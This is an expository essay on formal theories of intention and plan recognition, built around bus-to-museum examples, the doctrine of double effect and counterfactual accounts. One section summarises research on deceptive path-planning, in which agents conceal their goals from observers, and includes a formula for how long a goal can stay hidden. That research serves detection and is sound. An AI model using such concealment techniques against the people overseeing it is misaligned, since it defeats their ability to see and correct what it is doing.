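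It also cannot distinguish the traveller from a bus enthusiast. Suppose the traveller assigns a value of 2 to being at the museum, -1 to the ride and -3 to the walk. The enthusiast has the same values as before, and he too now rules out both riding and walking, as well as being at the museum without doing either.

| World | Museum visitor | Bus enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 | 1 |
| Home | 0 | 0 |
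| Walk | −1 | −2 |
| There anyway (implausible) | 2 | 0 |

Both men rank their plausible worlds in the same order, so under the definition they have the same intentions, and being at the museum is not among them. This is correct for the enthusiast but wrong for the visitor. They differ only in the last row, where the visitor would rather be at the museum without the ride and the enthusiast would rather have the ride. Neither expects to get to the museum without travelling, and the definition leaves out worlds the agent thinks implausible.

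The case therefore counts against the definition of intention, which misdescribes the visitor. The heuristic would lead an observer to the right conclusion about the visitor, but it does go wrong about the enthusiast, because he likes the ride. Sugimoto's model offers part of the remedy. His desirability order covers every world that the agent's knowledge allows, including implausible ones, so it can include the information in the last row, even though the definition does not use it. A designer could consult that information unless the agent knows for certain that he cannot be there anyway.

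The observer can also fill the gap by finding out whether the traveller would walk if there were no bus. If he prefers walking to staying at home, his ranking is Bus, Walk, Home. He is then at the museum in every plausible world except the worst, and the definition gives the intended result without the proviso. If he would stay at home, the observer has learned little, since the reluctant walker and the enthusiast would both stay at home.

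The proviso would exclude many ordinary visitors whose goal an observer could easily infer. For example, a visitor might consider it possible that he will ride part of the way and walk the rest, but prefer staying at home to doing both. The world in which he does both is then his worst, and he rides in it, so by the definition he does not intend to take the bus. The theorem applies only to travellers for whom the museum is worth the trouble of both journeys.

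### Preferences as input and as output

Sugimoto points out that preferences are inputs to plan recognition and sometimes also part of its output. In the theorem, the observer starts with the traveller's reluctance to travel, which can often be assumed about people in general. The observer then infers that this particular traveller would rather ride than walk and, given the proviso, would rather do both than miss the museum. A travel assistant could use the preference for the bus when suggesting how he might get home.

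Behaviour alone cannot establish an agent's preferences. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation an observer chooses to adopt, and that people tend to adopt the same interpretation of one another without noticing. The discussion behind his essay concerns pairs of explanations that fit the same behaviour. An agent may pursue an outcome competently, or it may want the opposite and pursue that so badly that it does the same things. For example, a man on the museum bus could in principle be trying to avoid the museum and failing completely.

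Sugimoto's observer excludes this possibility because the definitions of choice and intention assume that an agent aims at the best of the worlds he finds plausible. The observer can therefore infer from "he intends to ride" which worlds the traveller ranks highest. The intention does not show that the traveller is reluctant, since the enthusiast has the same intention. The observer has to learn about the reluctance in some other way, such as from general knowledge, by asking the traveller or from the traveller's behaviour on other occasions.

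An inferred preference may also be trivial or temporary. If the museum is fifty kilometres away and the traveller never considers walking, "he prefers the bus to walking" is true only because he has no plausible world in which he walks to compare with the ride, so a system that infers it learns nothing about his tastes. Even when there are worlds to compare, the preference covers only those he finds plausible at the time. Sugimoto proves that preferences about desirability can lapse as an agent's knowledge grows, although the underlying order of worlds stays fixed, because new knowledge can bring different worlds into consideration. If the traveller prefers the bus this morning but learns at noon that the drivers are on strike, the assistant would have to work out his preference again from the worlds that remain.

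## When does an observed action mislead the observer about the goal?

In the museum theorem, the observer already knows that the traveller intends to take the bus and that he believes it will get him to the museum. Real observers have to work this out from what they see, and can get it wrong. Someone who mistakes a bus enthusiast for a museum visitor has misjudged his preferences. Observers can also misjudge what an agent is doing, what she believes, or what her action will lead to in the circumstances.

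### Accidents, slips and arbitrary choices

An observed action can mislead the observer about the goal when the agent did not intend it, because the action-effect heuristic assumes an intended action. If a man reaching for the salt knocks over his neighbour's glass, an observer who thinks he meant to do it would conclude that he wanted to wet the tablecloth. In a slip, the agent tries to do one thing and does another. For example, a woman who wants the third floor may press the lift button for the fourth, and an observer who thinks she meant to press it would wrongly infer that she wants the fourth floor.

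Even Sugimoto's cautious assumption, that an agent who performs an action had not chosen to refrain from it, is too strong for accidents. Beliefs count as choices in his logic, so if the man at the table was sure that he would not knock over the glass, he had "chosen" not to, and by the assumption he cannot have knocked it over. To avoid this result, one has to say either that the assumption fails for accidents or that knocking over the glass was not an action. The second answer is more natural, but the observer must then decide what counts as an action before she can use the logic. She cannot use the logic to decide this, because Sugimoto places the performance of actions outside it.

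The agent's next action is usually more informative. The man apologises and reaches for a napkin, and the woman presses the button for the third floor as well. Even before she presses it, the observer can safely infer that she wants to go to another floor.

In Buridan cases the agent acts deliberately, but the observer can still read too much into her choice. Sugimoto's bookshop customer, for example, finds that he can afford only one item and likes the paperback and the magazine equally well. In each of his best worlds he buys one of them, and in his worst he buys neither. He therefore intends to buy "the paperback or the magazine" without intending to buy either in particular. If he carries the magazine to the till, an observer can reasonably infer that he wants something to read, but not that he wants anything only the magazine contains.

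The same reasoning applies to the woman who likes two museum buses equally well. Suppose one of them runs along the river. She expects either to take exactly one bus or to stay at home, and she likes staying at home least. She is at the museum in both of her best worlds and not in her worst, so she intends to be there. She sees the river in only one of her best worlds, so she does not intend to see it. An observer who finds her on the riverside bus can thus infer that she intends the effects that the two rides share. If he had first seen her let the other bus go by, he would have some reason to think that she wanted the view.

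### False and missing beliefs

An action can mislead observers about the agent's goal when they wrongly assume that the agent knows what they know. Sugimoto's theorem depends on the effects that the agent expects, which may differ from those the observer expects. For example, if a woman boards the harbour bus thinking it is the museum bus, an observer who reads the sign on the front will infer that she wants to be at the harbour. Similarly, if a man switches off a socket to change a lamp, unaware that it also powers the freezer, an observer who knows the wiring may suspect him of wanting to spoil the food.

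Persiani and Hellström's *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting* describes a computer system that manages a building and tries to predict where people are going. Its sensors detect which doors are closed. If someone walks to a closed door without first fetching the key, the system should infer that they wrongly believe the door is open.

Their method infers the agent's goal and beliefs together, on the assumption that she acts efficiently. For each combination of a goal and a set of beliefs, a planning program finds the shortest plan and also the shortest plan that includes the observed actions. The combination then receives a rationality score:

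R = exp(length of the shortest plan − length of the shortest plan that includes the observed actions)

The score is 1 if the observed actions waste nothing, and it falls as the waste grows. Suppose a person walks to a door without the key, and going back for it would take six extra steps. If her goal is in the room beyond, the belief that the door is closed scores e⁻⁶, or about 0.002, while the belief that it is open scores 1. But she might also know that the door is closed and want only to read a notice on it. That explanation scores 1 too, so an observer cannot tell from her actions which of the two is right.

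Persiani and Hellström tested the method on simulated agents in nine standard planning domains, including a logistics problem and a kitchen. The program had four candidate goals and started with a partly wrong estimate of the agent's beliefs, to which the researchers had added random facts. It identified the correct goal in 93 percent of cases after 30 percent of the actions, and in 94 percent of cases after 70 percent of the actions. The researchers give no corresponding success rate for beliefs, and they found that several combinations of goals and beliefs could make the same actions rational. The program could handle long sequences of actions only when the researchers gave it workable examples in advance.

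An observer using this method looks for beliefs that make behaviour efficient, so the method is poorly suited to slips. When the woman pressed the wrong lift button, the observer would suppose that she wanted the fourth floor or believed the button led to the third.

An agent with a false belief often reveals it when she discovers the truth. The woman on the harbour bus gets up in alarm when it turns towards the water, and the person at the door tries the handle and goes back for the key. Before the bus turns, the observer can conclude that the woman intends to go wherever she thinks it is going. If she is reading a museum guide, he can probably work out where that is.

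### Effects that depend on the setting

Even an observer who knows what the agent believes can go wrong by relying on what an action usually does. In an abstract included in *CLiFF Notes* (Stone and Levison, 1995), Christopher Geib gives the example of an agent who opens its hand while holding an object. The agent has stacked the object if something supports it, but otherwise the object falls and may break. An observer who expects the effects typical of a world of toy blocks would infer that a person letting go of a cup over a stone floor wants the cup to rest on something.

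Geib distinguishes an action, a set of movements, from its effects, the changes those movements cause. Planning programs of the time often did not separate them, so a designer who wanted a robot both to stack things and to drop them had to define two actions. Geib objects that this gives the program more possibilities to search and fails to capture that stacking and dropping both involve opening the hand.

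Someone stacking a cup and someone smashing it both want to stop holding it, so an observer can infer that goal before looking at what is under the agent's hand. Looking there then tells him which further effect to expect. But he should also consider whether the agent looked, because a person who lets go of a cup beside a table may have thought the table was underneath it.

### Steps towards a later goal

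A woman takes the bus to the museum because a friend has promised to wait for her on the steps. An observer who infers that she intends to be at the museum is right in a sense, but he is wrong if he also infers that she wants to see the paintings.

Sugimoto's definitions distinguish between the two goals if the agent is unsure whether her friend will come. Suppose she considers three worlds plausible. In the best, she makes the trip and meets her friend. In the second best, she stays at home, and in the worst, she makes the trip and finds nobody there. She intends to meet her friend because that happens in the best world and not in the worst. By the strict definition, she doesn't intend to ride the bus or reach the museum, because she also does both in the worst world. Both are generalized intentions, things she wants because meeting her friend requires them. Sugimoto's theorem doesn't apply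 to her because it requires a strict intention to take the bus, but the observer can still conclude that she wants to be at the museum as a step to something else.

The difference matters when someone wants to help. In one of Sugimoto's examples, an agent knows that his companion wants to enter a museum and plans to tell the companion where the bus starts. If the agent learns that the museum is closed, he no longer adopts the companion's goal, because the companion cannot achieve it. An assistant that applied this reasoning to the woman on the bus would withhold directions she still needs, since her friend can wait outside a closed museum. Her behaviour on arrival would show her goal, but by then help would be too late. The assistant could instead tell her that the museum is closed and ask whether she still wants to go.

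### Habit

A man who habitually switches on the radio when he enters the kitchen may do so even when he has come in to make a phone call, and then switch it off at once. An observer using the heuristic would infer that he wanted to listen to the radio, although he needs silence. In Sugimoto's logic, an agent's intentions depend only on which worlds he currently finds plausible and how he ranks them, so the logic cannot represent habitual actions.

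An observer can usually infer the goal of a habitual action correctly. A commuter who boards the same bus every morning without thinking does want to get to work. The inference becomes unreliable when circumstances have changed but the behaviour has not, for instance if the commuter walks to the bus stop on a public holiday. To find out whether an action is merely habitual, the observer can check whether the agent still does it when its usual effect would be useless. An observer who knows only that the action is a habit can infer that the agent usually wants its effect, but needs other evidence that the agent wants it today.

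### Agents who know they are being watched

The agents described so far do not act with an observer in mind. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues follow the computer scientist Sandra Carberry in distinguishing three situations. In "keyhole recognition", agents are unaware of the observer or do not change their behaviour because of the observer. In "intended recognition", they want the observer to understand their goal, like the traveller who asks the railway clerk about the Windsor train. In "adversarial recognition", they try to prevent the observer from understanding it.

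Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, divide the methods of deceptive agents into simulation, which shows the observer something false, and dissimulation, which hides the truth. A burglar whose target is the museum is simulating if he walks towards the library before doubling back, and dissimulating if he takes a road that leads to both.

Masters and colleagues estimate how probable each goal is from how much closer the agent has come to it since setting out. Suppose a passenger boards a bus six stops before the museum and four before the library. Until the library, every stop brings her equally closer to both, so if they were equally probable at the start, they remain so. The museum becomes more probable only if she stays on. The researchers give a formula for the distance from a goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable:

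radius(g) = min over other goals g′ of ½ [cost(g, g′) + cost(start, g) − cost(start, g′)]

Here "cost" means the number of stops from one place to another. For the museum, the radius is ½ (2 + 6 − 4) = 2 stops, so an agent can conceal that she is going there only until she passes the library.

Masters and colleagues tested how people respond to concealment by showing 30 participants videos of simulated robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and planes carrying chemicals. Some goals were safe and others dangerous, such as stealing a box or touching an MRI scanner. Participants could press one button when they became suspicious, and then another to stop the agent. Some agents went straight to their goals. Ambiguous agents moved so that a dangerous goal stayed about as probable as a safe one, while loitering agents moved at random near a dangerous goal. Misleading agents repeatedly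 went halfway to a dangerous goal and then turned towards a random spot, until they were within the radius.

| Behaviour | Trials flagged as suspicious | Average steps before flagging | Average steps from nearest dangerous goal when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
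| Ambiguous | 84.7% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Misleading | 88.4% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Concealment delayed suspicion but seldom prevented it. Ambiguous and misleading agents came about three steps closer before participants flagged them. This distance is better evidence that concealment worked than the number of steps taken, because a longer route takes more steps anyway. Participants knew that the agents might be aware of being watched and that some might have bad intentions. They judged only whether an agent was dangerous, so the study does not show which goals they inferred.

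In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 69 participants the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of an agent's path across a map and asked them to estimate which of three or five destinations it was heading for. Some agents took direct routes. Deceptive agents chose moves that suited several destinations, or mixed in moves that suited none. Accuracy was close to chance at 25 percent of the path and improved as participants saw more, but overall they identified the deceptive agents' destinations less reliably than those of the direct agents.

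The researchers had told participants that the agent might be hiding its destination, and this warning may have misled them. Early in the path, participants on average thought some false destination was more likely than the true one, even when the agent was heading straight for the true one. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants were expecting a trick.

Misleading detours may deceive observers more than ambiguous paths do. According to *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa showed that exaggerated paths, which head for a false goal, deceive people more than ambiguous ones. Masters and colleagues found a similar pattern, although the difference in steps between their misleading and ambiguous agents narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

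An observer can also notice detours because they make the path longer. In computer tests by Liu and colleagues, the agents that made the most senseless moves sometimes travelled more than four times as far as necessary. An observer can compare the path with the shortest route to each likely goal and become wary if it fits none of them, but he still won't know what the agent wants. As Masters and colleagues point out, programs that assume rational behaviour can flag such a path but cannot explain it, and a person who is lost may produce one too.

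When a misleading agent turns off towards a random spot, the heuristic correctly implies that the agent intends to be at that spot. But the agent goes there to give the observer a false belief. Walking somewhere doesn't typically have that effect, so the observer can't infer this purpose from the heuristic. The observer can safely conclude only that the real goal is among those the agent can still reach. Watching for longer will usually narrow these down, but an observer such as a museum guard may have to act before then.

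## If an action has several effects, which of them are intended?

Once the observer counts the loss of the fare as an effect of the bus ride, they can no longer use the action-effect heuristic alone to identify which effect the passenger intends. Sugimoto proves one theorem for an observer who knows the passenger's relevant preferences, and another for an observer who has to rely on general views about what people tend to intend.

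### When the observer knows the passenger's preferences

In Theorem 14.11, the observer knows four things about the passenger:

| What the observer knows | In symbols |
|---|---|
| He believes that if he takes the bus, he will be at the museum and will have spent money | Bel(bus ⊃ museum ∧ spend) |
| All else equal, he would rather not take the bus | ¬bus ≻ bus |
| All else equal, he would rather neither ride nor spend money than ride | ¬bus ∧ ¬spend ≻ bus |
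| He intends to take the bus | Int(bus) |

The observer can deduce from these facts that the passenger intends to be at the museum. The proof compares the five worlds that fit his belief about the bus. "Home" stands for anywhere except the museum.

| World | Takes the bus | At the museum | Spends money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride | yes | yes | yes |
| There, money spent | no | yes | yes |
| There, money kept | no | yes | no |
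| Home, money spent | no | no | yes |
| Home, money kept | no | no | no |

Because he intends to ride, he rides in all the best of his plausible worlds, so Ride must be the only best world. But he is reluctant to ride, so he ranks "There, money spent" above Ride, and he would rather neither ride nor spend, so he ranks "There, money kept" above it too. He must therefore find both implausible, or Ride would not be the best. In the three remaining worlds, he is at the museum exactly when he takes the bus, so if he intends one, he also intends the other.

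The third fact in the list rules out people who ride the bus to spend money. Suppose a tourist on the last day of his holiday wants to use up his foreign coins and can find nothing else to buy. Spending them is worth 2 to him, the ride itself is worth −1, and he doesn't care about the museum. Ride scores 1, "There, money kept" and "Home, money kept" score 0, and he finds the other two worlds implausible. He intends to take the bus, but he does not intend to be at the museum, because he is there in one of his worst worlds. He satisfies every condition of the theorem except the third.

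The third condition also excludes visitors who could walk for free but would rather pay for the bus, unless the designer adds walking to the model, as with taxis in the earlier theorem.

### When the observer has to guess

Theorem 14.12 drops the third fact. The observer can still deduce that the passenger intends the combination "he is at the museum and spends money", because his reluctance to ride leaves Ride as the only plausible world in which both are true. But as the example of the pair of shoes showed, someone can intend a combination without intending either part. The observer therefore adds two assumptions about what is plausible:

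- Someone who intends the combination more plausibly intends at least one of its parts than neither.
- A passenger more plausibly intends to be at the museum than to spend money.

With these assumptions, the observer comes to believe that the passenger intends to be at the museum. Unlike the conclusion of Theorem 14.11, this conclusion can be false even if everything the observer knows is true, as it would be for the tourist with the coins.

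The second assumption nearly states the answer, since a designer who writes it down has already decided which effect people usually want. It can still be useful because it covers every passenger about whom the observer knows nothing special. Sugimoto's priorities also let a designer make exceptions. For example, a higher-priority assumption that tourists want to use up their coins on the last day would override the general one.

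### Intending two things together

An agent who intends the combination "A and B" also intends A if she unconditionally prefers A to B and does not believe that B implies A (Theorem 13.2).

A is true in all her best worlds, because "A and B" is. To see why A is false in all her worst worlds, suppose it were true in one of them. B would then be false in that world, because "A and B" is false there. But she finds at least one world plausible in which B is true without A, and she ranks it below every world in which A is true without B. It would therefore rank below one of her worst worlds, which is impossible.

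For the passenger, A is being at the museum and B is spending money. He must consider it possible that he will spend money without being at the museum, perhaps on a lunch delivered to his home. He must also rank every plausible world in which he is at the museum and keeps his money above every one in which he spends money elsewhere. The tourist shows why the theorem needs the condition about belief. He believes he will spend his coins only if he goes to the museum, so he considers no world plausible in which he spends them elsewhere. The preference then holds trivially, but he does not intend to be at the museum.

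A second part of the theorem covers alternatives. Someone who intends "A or B" also intends A if they unconditionally prefer A and think A is possible without B. In both parts, the theorem shows that one sentence is intended but does not settle whether the other is.

### Does the passenger intend to spend money?

Sugimoto writes that because spending money is "clearly not desirable", an observer can easily choose the intended effect. The three theorems help the observer find an effect that the passenger intends, but none of them implies that he does not intend to spend the money. In some cases, the definition of intention implies that he does intend to spend it.

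Suppose the passenger believes that he will spend money if and only if he takes the bus. Sugimoto does not discuss this case, but his definitions imply an answer. "He takes the bus" and "he will spend money" are true in the same plausible worlds, so the passenger intends both or neither. Since he intends to take the bus, he also intends to spend money.

It makes no difference if he would rather keep his money, all else equal. His only plausible worlds are now Ride and "Home, money kept", which also differ in whether he rides and whether he is at the museum, so this preference does not determine which of the two he prefers.

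The result changes if the passenger thinks he might spend money at home. "Home, money spent" is then plausible, and it is his worst world if he would rather keep his money. Since he spends money in that world, by the definition he no longer intends to spend money. So a passenger who might order lunch at home does not intend to spend money, while one with a full fridge does, even if they feel the same about the fare. The problem gets worse if the effect is described more exactly, as paying a bus fare for the journey. Nobody who stays at home pays that fare, so by the definition both passengers intend to pay it.

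A passenger does intend to hand over the fare as a step towards the museum, because he has to pay the driver before he can ride. But he does not need to be poorer afterwards to reach the museum, and the derivation applies to that effect too.

The mistake could affect how a system helps people. A travel assistant that adopts people's intentions as its own goals, like the helpful companion in Sugimoto's museum example, would adopt the goal of having the passenger spend money. If it knew of a free shuttle he had not heard of, it would have a reason to recommend the bus instead.

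The designer cannot just remove the principle that causes the problem, because Theorem 14.11 relies on the same reasoning to conclude that the passenger intends to be at the museum. He believes that he will be at the museum if and only if he takes the bus. When he also believes that he will spend money if and only if he takes the bus, the definition cannot distinguish between the two effects.

### The two bombers and the doctrine of double effect

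Philosophers discuss the same problem using cases with higher stakes. According to *Double Effect*, a page on the Information Philosopher website, Bratman based his well-known bomber examples on earlier ones by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The strategic bomber, also called the tactical bomber, attacks a military target such as a munitions factory and foresees that his bombs will kill civilians nearby. Even if both are equally certain of causing the same number of deaths, many people judge that only the terror bomber intends the deaths.

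Sugimoto's definition does not support this judgement. If the strategic bomber believes that the civilians will die if and only if he bombs the factory, then by that definition he intends their deaths, for the same reason that the passenger intends to spend money. His regret makes no difference, because he thinks it implausible that he could destroy the factory and the civilians would survive.

According to the doctrine of double effect, the difference between the bombers matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life. In later versions, someone may do something with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

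- The act itself is good or morally neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Supporters cite cases where the distinction seems obvious. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades foresees his own death, but we don't regard his death as suicide. The distinction should also affect what people do. According to the encyclopedia, someone who regrets causing a harm can be expected to try to avoid or reduce it. A strategic bomber might wait until the houses near the factory were empty, while a terror bomber would have no reason to, so an observer could look for such precautions.

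Some critics deny that intentions matter morally, but for an observer the problem of closeness is a more important objection. As Delaney explains in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, a bad effect that looks intended may be only a foreseen effect closely connected to a neutral one that the agent does intend. The terror bomber, for example, could claim that he intends only that the enemy believe the civilians are dead, and that he would be delighted if they turned up alive after the war. On this account he merely foresees their deaths, just as the strategic bomber does. Few people would accept this excuse, but it is hard to say how close an effect must be to what the agent intends for it to count as intended too.

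Medical examples raise the same difficulty. Supporters of the doctrine of double effect traditionally say that a doctor who performs an abortion to save a woman's life intends the death of the fetus, but that a doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb only foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments that the death could be a side effect in both cases, and arguments that it could be part of the doctor's means in both. It concludes that nobody has found a clear solution.

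The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different test, which is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement. The terror bomber does this, whether or not he needs the civilians to die, and the strategic bomber does not. But Quinn accepts that some of the harms his test condemns are not strictly intended, so an observer cannot use the test to determine what the agent intends. The test also applies to the soldier on the grenade, who deliberately involves himself. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that person intended the harm as a means of saving the others. The soldier's own act has the same structure, so it is no longer a clear example of a harm that the agent merely foresees.

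People's judgements about such cases may also depend on whether they approve of the act. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it kills one. Someone may say that he foresaw the death but didn't intend it, and that he would have intended it if he had diverted the trolley to spare a rare wildflower. The death is no more useful to him in the second case than in the first. If disapproval explains the difference, these judgements are weak evidence about which effects the agent intends.

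Agents can be clearly responsible for effects they do not intend, and this responsibility may make the effects seem intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. One can therefore blame the strategic bomber for the deaths without claiming that he intended them.

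A formal theory of intention can classify too many effects as intended, or too few. Under Sugimoto's definition, the passenger intends to lose his money, while under a theory that separates effects too finely, the terror bomber would not intend the deaths.

### Effects that answer the agent's question

Beddor and Goldstein (2023), in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, argue that people intend things only relative to the question of what to do. They represent this question as a decision problem, which divides possible worlds into the options the agent is considering. On their account, an agent intends what a sentence describes if the sentence is true in every world where all her intentions succeed, and if the worlds where it is true are exactly those that make up one or more of her options.

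In one example, Carol intends to get drunk. She believes that she must buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. Her four options are to buy and drink, to buy without drinking, to drink without buying, and to do neither. "Carol buys alcohol" matches the first two options taken together, so she can intend it. "Carol has a hangover" does not match any set of options, because some worlds within an option contain a hangover and others do not. She therefore foresees the hangover without intending it.

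Beddor and Goldstein want their account to imply that Carol intends to buy alcohol, so they require a decision problem to include whatever the agent believes is a necessary means to one of her options. They do not require it to include side effects. They argue that thinking about possible actions takes effort, and that people have good reason to spend that effort on the means. Carol is more likely to get her drink if she considers whether to buy alcohol, but not if she considers whether to have a hangover.

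The passenger's options might be to ride to the museum or stay at home. Whether he can intend the visit without intending to be poorer depends on which possible worlds the options cover. Beddor and Goldstein leave this open, but one of their suggestions is to include only worlds consistent with the agent's beliefs. If the passenger believes that he will be poorer if and only if he rides, then "he is poorer" is true in exactly the included worlds where he rides, so he intends to be poorer too. To avoid this, the designer has to include worlds that the passenger does not expect, such as one in which he rides for free.

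Beddor and Goldstein themselves discuss another difficulty. Suppose a "reflective carouser" thinks about the hangover before deciding to drink. If her decision problem contains everything she deliberates about, it includes the hangover, and the theory implies that she intends to have one. They note that the tactical bomber raises a similar problem. A bomber who thinks carefully about the civilians would intend their deaths, while one who never considers them would not. This result is awkward for supporters of double effect, who expect agents to consider less harmful alternatives.

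They suggest leaving out any action that the agent does not believe will help satisfy her desires. The reflective carouser believes that buying and drinking will help, but not that the hangover will. This repair gives the right answer, but it relies on what the agent wants and what she thinks will cause it, so deliberation alone no longer determines what she intends.

### Distinguishing sentences that are true in the same worlds

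Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) go further in *Hyperintensional Intention*, arguing that someone can intend one thing without intending another even when she knows that the two always occur together. In one example, a citizen knows that a monarch will spend her taxes on official ceremonies if she pays them, and that he can't if she doesn't. She intends to pay her taxes, but she need not intend that they fund ceremonies.

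In another example, a customer asks a clerk for a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows this is the one o'clock train from platform 2. He intends to sell a ticket for train (2;13), but the platform and the time play no part in his choice, so he does not intend to sell a ticket for a train from platform 2. Beddor and Goldstein's theory cannot describe the clerk this way, even when refined to take account of what a sentence is about. They define both subject matters and decision problems as divisions of possible worlds, and the two descriptions of the ticket divide the worlds identically.

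A theory is hyperintensional if it can treat two sentences differently even when they are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün do this by taking decision problems as basic and specifying separately which sentences bear on which problems. In their theory, an agent intends a sentence if it is true in all the worlds where her intentions succeed and it bears on the problem she is trying to solve.

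The passenger's case fits a small model from one of their proofs. Suppose one problem is where to spend the afternoon, another is how to manage his money, and a third combines the two. "He is at the museum" bears on the first problem and the combined one, while "he is poorer" bears on the second and the combined one. If he is thinking only about his afternoon, he intends to be at the museum but does not intend to be poorer, even if the two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds.

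Their logic also contains a rule that resembles the action-effect heuristic. If an agent intends an action, knows that it will have some effect, and the effect bears on the problem she is trying to solve, then she intends the effect. This rule gives the right result for the bus enthusiast without any assumption about whether he is reluctant to ride, because the museum has no bearing on his problem.

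Unlike Sugimoto's definition, the logic implies that anyone who intends "A and B" intends A and intends B, so the passenger cannot intend "he is at the museum and is poorer" unless he also intends to be poorer. Beddor and Goldstein support this principle by pointing out that it sounds irrational to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix but does not intend to ski at Chamonix. Sugimoto's definition allows her to have the first intention without the second if skiing only at Chamonix would be her worst outcome.

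Khaitovich and Özgün's approach also has problems. It implies that a passenger who plans his afternoon and his budget together intends to be poorer, because he is working on the combined problem, much as the reflective carouser intends her hangover. The logic also lacks Beddor and Goldstein's rule about necessary means. Under that rule, a terror bomber who believes he must kill the civilians to make the enemy think they are dead intends to kill them. Without it, a designer could describe his problem as creating that impression, and he would not intend the deaths.

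Khaitovich and Özgün leave the agent's beliefs and a formal account of control for later work. Their model also has no ranking of outcomes from which an observer could work out the agent's problem, so the observer has to find it out some other way. If the passenger is reading the museum's opening hours, he is probably planning his afternoon. If he is counting out the last of his foreign coins, he may be trying to get rid of them.

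## Can a counterfactual test separate intended effects from side effects?

In the counterfactual test, an observer supposes that something other than the action has secured an effect, and asks whether the agent would still have reason to act. If not, the agent intends the effect. If so, it is a side effect, unless the agent has several reasons for acting and the others would be enough. For example, a passenger who takes the bus to the museum would have no reason to ride if he were going to be at the museum anyway, so he intends to get there. He would still ride if he had already lost the price of the fare, perhaps on a ticket he couldn't return, so losing that money is a side effect.

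Sugimoto's definition cannot separate these two effects when the passenger believes they always go together, because it covers only the worlds he finds plausible. The counterfactual test also includes worlds he doesn't expect, in which his action causes one effect without the other.

### Causal models

Anyone who applies the test has to decide what else would change if the passenger were at the museum without riding. Causal models make this exact. A causal model has variables, such as whether he takes the bus, and equations that show how some variables depend on others. Two equations are enough for a simple museum trip:

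museum = bus

poorer = bus

An intervention can represent arrival by some other means by replacing the first equation with a fixed value, museum = true, and leaving the second unchanged. If the passenger now doesn't take the bus, he is still at the museum but has not paid the fare. An observer who only learned that he was at the museum, however, would conclude that he had probably taken the bus and paid for it. Intervening on an effect doesn't change its causes, but it does change whatever depends on that effect. If seeing the paintings depends on being at the museum, he can now see them.

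### Fixing a set of effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine causal models with probabilities and utilities. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and they compare this action with a set of alternatives, the reference actions. An agent intends to affect a set of variables by her action if two conditions hold:

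- Once these variables have the values that her action would give them, some reference action is at least as good as her action.
- No smaller set of variables has this property.

She also intends to affect each variable in such a set.

In the main example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. If we ignore the risk of prison, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get 100 without the bomb, so he would have no reason to plant it. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, he would get nothing without the bomb and 100 with it, so he would still plant it. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

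Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then change the example so that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would wrongly imply that he intends neither, so the definition tests sets of outcomes. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were guaranteed, but he still would if only one were, so he intends both.

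The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects from counting as intended. In the original example, securing both deaths would make the bomb pointless, but so would securing Rufus's death alone. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates the condition so that it rules out only smaller sets that include the effect in question. Under that wording, Louis would intend to kill Sibella even when her death is worth nothing to him, because the set of both deaths is enough and no smaller set containing her death is.

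An agent can intend to affect something without intending what actually happens to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung as the only hope of curing his cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. They therefore add that an intended outcome must be one the agent considers possible, and the best of those her action might produce. They admit that this fits poorly when success is unlikely. A person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but it would be odd to say she intends to, and she might be happy with a smaller one.

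On this definition, what an agent intends can depend on the reference actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school or clinic he supports at 1 and loses 1 in overheads if he runs a programme. Programme A would support five schools and four clinics, and programme B two schools and five clinics. He chooses A, which is worth 8 to him. The table gives the value of his alternatives when something else brings about the results of A.

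| Secured without programme A | Programme B | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Five schools and four clinics | 8 | 9 |

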